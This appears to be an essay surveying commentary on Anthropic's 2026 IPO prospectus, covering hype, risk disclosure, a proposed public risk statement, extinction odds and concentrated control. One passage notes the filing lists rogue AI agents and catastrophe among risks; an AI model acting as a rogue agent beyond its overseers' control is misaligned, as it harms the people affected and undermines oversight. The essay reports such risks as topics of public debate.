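Lepore finds Anthropic's offer strikingly similar to one made by John Adolphus Etzler, a German engineer who had moved to the United States, because Anthropic, like Etzler, asks people to invest in the possibility of paradise. In a treatise published in Pittsburgh in 1833, Etzler promised a paradise without labor, where people would live far longer and machines driven by sun, wind and sea would supply everything they needed. He offered $20 shares in an association to create it, and said this would take no more than ten years.

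Etzler and his followers raised enough money to try the plan in Venezuela in the 1840s, but the machines meant to do the work did not exist yet. Dozens of settlers died of disease or hunger or ended up in hospital with malnutrition, and Etzler disappeared soon afterward.

Lepore concedes that Anthropic, unlike Etzler, has technology that works. It also has customers, who can stop paying if Claude does not do the job. Ro (2026) notes in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’* that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Unlike Etzler's shareholders, who owned part of a plan, someone who buys Anthropic's shares therefore owns part of a real business even if paradise never arrives.

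The comparison with Etzler holds better for the parts of the vision that Anthropic can't sell yet. Revenue from coding is weak evidence that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease or raise the growth rate of the world economy. Etzler was also easier to hold to account because, unlike Anthropic, he set a deadline.

He was also partly right about the technology. Wind and sunlight now generate more than a tenth of the world's electricity, but that came almost two centuries too late for his backers, who needed the machines in the 1840s.

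Lepore's other objection comes from Henry David Thoreau, who reviewed the second edition of Etzler's book in 1843. Thoreau mocked Etzler's arrogance, doubted that faster, more efficient machines would make people happy, and wondered how much horsepower love would amount to. Anthropic could meet every economic forecast in its prospectus without answering Thoreau's doubt about happiness. Its best reply is probably medicine, because a cure for cancer would improve people's lives whatever they thought of the machine that found it.

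### Was it hype?

Amodei wrote in 2024 that it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", Wall Street slang for hyping assets you own. Heffernan (2026) recalls the remark in *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* and thinks Amodei is surely doing it now. An earlier New Republic article, *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, treats AI companies' warnings as self-promotion too, pointing out that companies such as Anthropic regularly raise the alarm about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars.

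A prospectus exists to sell shares, so Amodei could hardly avoid promoting his own financial interests in one. The charge about warnings is harder to assess. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may attract investors. But caution did not always help Anthropic's image as a business. Hobart, who now thinks highly of the company, writes that he was slow to take it seriously because it looked like a more cautious and less commercial version of OpenAI.

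Checking how earlier forecasts turned out is more useful than pointing to a motive to exaggerate, which doesn't show that anyone did. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) missed by the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

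Todd was more bullish than most, yet he had predicted that AI models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. They reached 94% by September.

This is the best reply to the charge of hype, and it should make skeptics less confident. However, Todd found that one group, the leaders of AI companies, had been slightly too optimistic, and the prospectus is a forecast by such leaders. Sales and test scores also differ from national output, on which AI's effect was still small in 2026. Forecasters could have underestimated the models for 18 months and still be right that the economy will change slowly.

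Sloan (2026), in *The end of the beginning*, accepts the size of the vision but not the speed. He calls Claude Anthropic's Apple II, the home computer Apple was selling when it went public in 1980, before it had the Mac or the iPhone. Amazon had no cloud business when it went public in 1997, and Google had no YouTube or Chrome when it did in 2004. Sloan expects Anthropic's products to change just as completely. He also thinks that anyone who believes the finish line is in sight is fooling themselves, and that robotics will need decades of refinement. His view is favorable to Anthropic, but it contradicts the word "rapidly" in the prospectus. His examples are all companies that succeeded, and many others that listed in the same years failed.

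Azhar imagines AI companies collecting a tithe on the economy. Intangible assets such as software and patents make up 92% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and he thinks AI could compete for all of that 92% without controlling robots or other machines.

But much of that value depends on scarcity. A patent is valuable because it bars competitors from using the invention, and a software company's code loses value once its customers can have AI write a substitute. AI could therefore produce many useful intangibles while lowering the price of existing ones. That would be good for the economy, but it would leave much less than 92% for Anthropic to compete for.

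Ro takes no side on the shares, but he warns confident critics that commentators called SpaceX's valuation ridiculous in June, and its shares were still above their offer price in late October. He also points out that a company's value depends more on the profits investors expect than on its past losses. Anthropic's losses alone are therefore poor evidence of hype.

### A second prospectus for the public

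Anthropic spends about 69,800 words, roughly 30% of the filing, on risks. Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that almost all of this discussion concerns risks to shareholders. The filing mentions job losses, rogue AI agents and catastrophe, but as risks to Anthropic. It also warns that the company's public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation".

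The SEC's rule on risk factors, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Harm to other people belongs in that discussion only if it could hurt shareholders through a lawsuit, a new law or lost customers.

Suppose a bank uses Claude to screen loan applications and wrongly rejects 10,000 people. Investors need to know about the errors if those people might sue Anthropic or the bank might cancel its contract. But if the applicants never find out why the bank rejected them, Anthropic loses nothing, so the harm doesn't belong in its prospectus.

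Chakravorti therefore wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products do to everyone else. He would start from a register of AI harms he has assembled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries come from investigations, court cases, and media and technical reports. They record how severe each harm was, who bore it and whether a remedy is ready. The entries include the cases of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying too much on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content.

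The statement would also have to specify who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills.

This part of the proposal affects the promised economic gains because checking takes time. Peter McCrory's estimate that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth is based on the time Claude saves its users. If checking took a quarter of that time and the estimate didn't account for it, the gain would be about 1.35 points, less than computers and the internet added during their boom.

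Anthropic already has a duty that resembles the proposal. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must report on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. The duty is also weak. Delaware requires the report only every two years and only to stockholders. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the company's duty to balance stockholders' interests with other people's, so the rejected loan applicants could not sue.

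The main difficulty with a public statement is deciding which company is responsible for which harms. The Dutch case began before Anthropic existed, and the Kenyan worker was labeling text for OpenAI's benefit. Anthropic would also have good reason to write as little as possible in a document that plaintiffs could quote in court. Chakravorti's proposal would probably work better as a rule for the whole industry, with an outside body keeping the register.

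Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) complains more bluntly that investors can buy a share of the upside, but nobody can pay to escape the downside. It is right about the downside, but its account of the upside is incomplete, because Nordhaus's research suggests that customers, not investors, receive most of the benefit of an innovation. A fair public statement would include customers' gains too. But the people who gain are often not the people who are harmed, so a large total gain would not settle whether the harm is justified.

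### Too calm or too alarming

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it was trying to sound like a normal company. A month later, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which supports him on the second point. The delay is also evidence against another of his conclusions, that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic still wants common rules for longer pauses.

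He complains of a lack of candor but thinks well of the business. He points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and he calls the company profitable based on its cash flow.

Carpenter counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the filing but still found it full of euphemism. For example, Anthropic warns that if flaws spread from each Claude model to the next, its ability to release "useful AI models could be adversely affected". Lepore noticed a similar warning that public fear of a catastrophe could damage Anthropic's brand even if Claude never causes one. Nolan found that the filing lists human extinction as a risk alongside the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

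Other readers thought the warnings went too far. Reece (2026), a software developer, responded to Reuters' report on the draft with "Yawn". He puts the risk to humanity at 0% and is tired of extreme rhetoric, though he still wants AI companies to be careful. He gives little reason for the 0% beyond human resilience, so his view is better evidence of fatigue with such warnings than of the size of the risk.

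Weeks before the draft prospectus leaked, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to write its own version of the disclosure. The risk is hard for lawyers to word because shareholders can lose only what their shares cost, which makes human extinction no worse than bankruptcy for the purposes of a prospectus.

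In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance of losing everything over ten years lowers an investor's expected return by about one percentage point a year. Someone who bought at the offer price and otherwise expected 10% to 13% a year would expect about 9% to 12%.

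Many investors would accept that discount, but the same probability would be intolerable in a bridge or an airliner. The calm tone that Mowshowitz dislikes may be partly due to public relations, but it also comes from discussing extinction in a document meant to help investors value their shares.

Anthropic declined to comment on Reuters' story about the draft in September. Its closest thing to a response came on the first day of trading, when Amodei spoke before ringing the opening bell. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him as saying that there is "a gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it, and that Anthropic has been obsessed with it from the start. His remark affirms the company's commitment to safety but doesn't explain why the prospectus describes the danger so mildly.

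### Speculation and concentrated power

In his essay for In These Times, a left-wing magazine, Alberto Toscano borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's definition of a racketeer as someone who produces a danger and then sells protection from it. Toscano thinks the AI industry does this by warning of catastrophe while insisting that the world must let it build superintelligence. Spending on chips and data centers has become a main source of American growth, so governments and markets have a lot to lose if the building stops.

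He also points to the stakes that Anthropic's suppliers hold in the company. Amazon has invested $18 billion and holds a stake valued at over $250 billion, while Google has invested $33 billion and holds one valued at over $140 billion. Both companies also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, so they profit from both their stakes and the rentals when investors believe in the vision.

"Racket" fits poorly in one respect, because a racketeer can call off the danger, whereas OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on if Anthropic closed tomorrow. Anthropic's sales are also real, even though its suppliers hold stakes in it, since thousands of unrelated businesses pay for Claude. But Toscano is still right that part of today's growth comes from building for demand that Anthropic and its partners predict, and that this part would disappear if the prediction failed.

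Eskow shares the worry about a bubble. He writes that during the housing bubble, people at least agreed on what houses were for. He thinks Anthropic goes further than its competitors in treating its models as humanlike, and he objects to its claim that humans can now build intelligence. In his view, the models reproduce what human intelligence has made, such as text and code, but are not intelligent themselves.

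The economic forecast doesn't depend on whether anything in the model counts as intelligence. Employers pay programmers for working software, and they will pay for software from Claude if it works. Eskow's distinction would matter economically if it marked a limit on what the models can do, for instance if they could only recombine existing work. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem makes it hard to argue that such a limit exists.

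Critics disagree about who will control Anthropic now that it is public. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, expects shareholders to push it to put profit before safety. Lepore worries instead that seven founders will largely decide what counts as a public benefit. The founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote, which supports her account. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

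The law professor Ann Lipton, whom Tangermann quotes, says the trust and the founders have the real power, so people must decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests. Even without votes, outside shareholders could put pressure on Anthropic through its share price. A low price would hurt the company because it may need to sell more shares to pay for its computing contracts, and it pays employees partly in stock.

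Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, is more concerned about the new fortunes. Many of Anthropic's employees belong to or sympathize with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, far more than most billionaires give. But if Anthropic captures a large part of AI's gains, a small group with similar beliefs will choose which causes receive the money.

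Blakeley (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us*, argues that the founders and bankers were certain to make money while everyone else bore the risk. The banks earned $550 million in fees, and Amodei reportedly planned to sell about $250 million of shares. Grech (2026), in *You Were Enrolled*, thinks some critics have overreached here, because only about 2% of the shares offered came from existing holders. The founders' fortunes remain almost entirely in Anthropic stock, so they will lose heavily if the vision fails.

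Grech complains instead that most of the people whose work AI is supposed to transform had no chance to share in a fourfold rise in Anthropic's value. Private investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, and the public could first buy shares in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.
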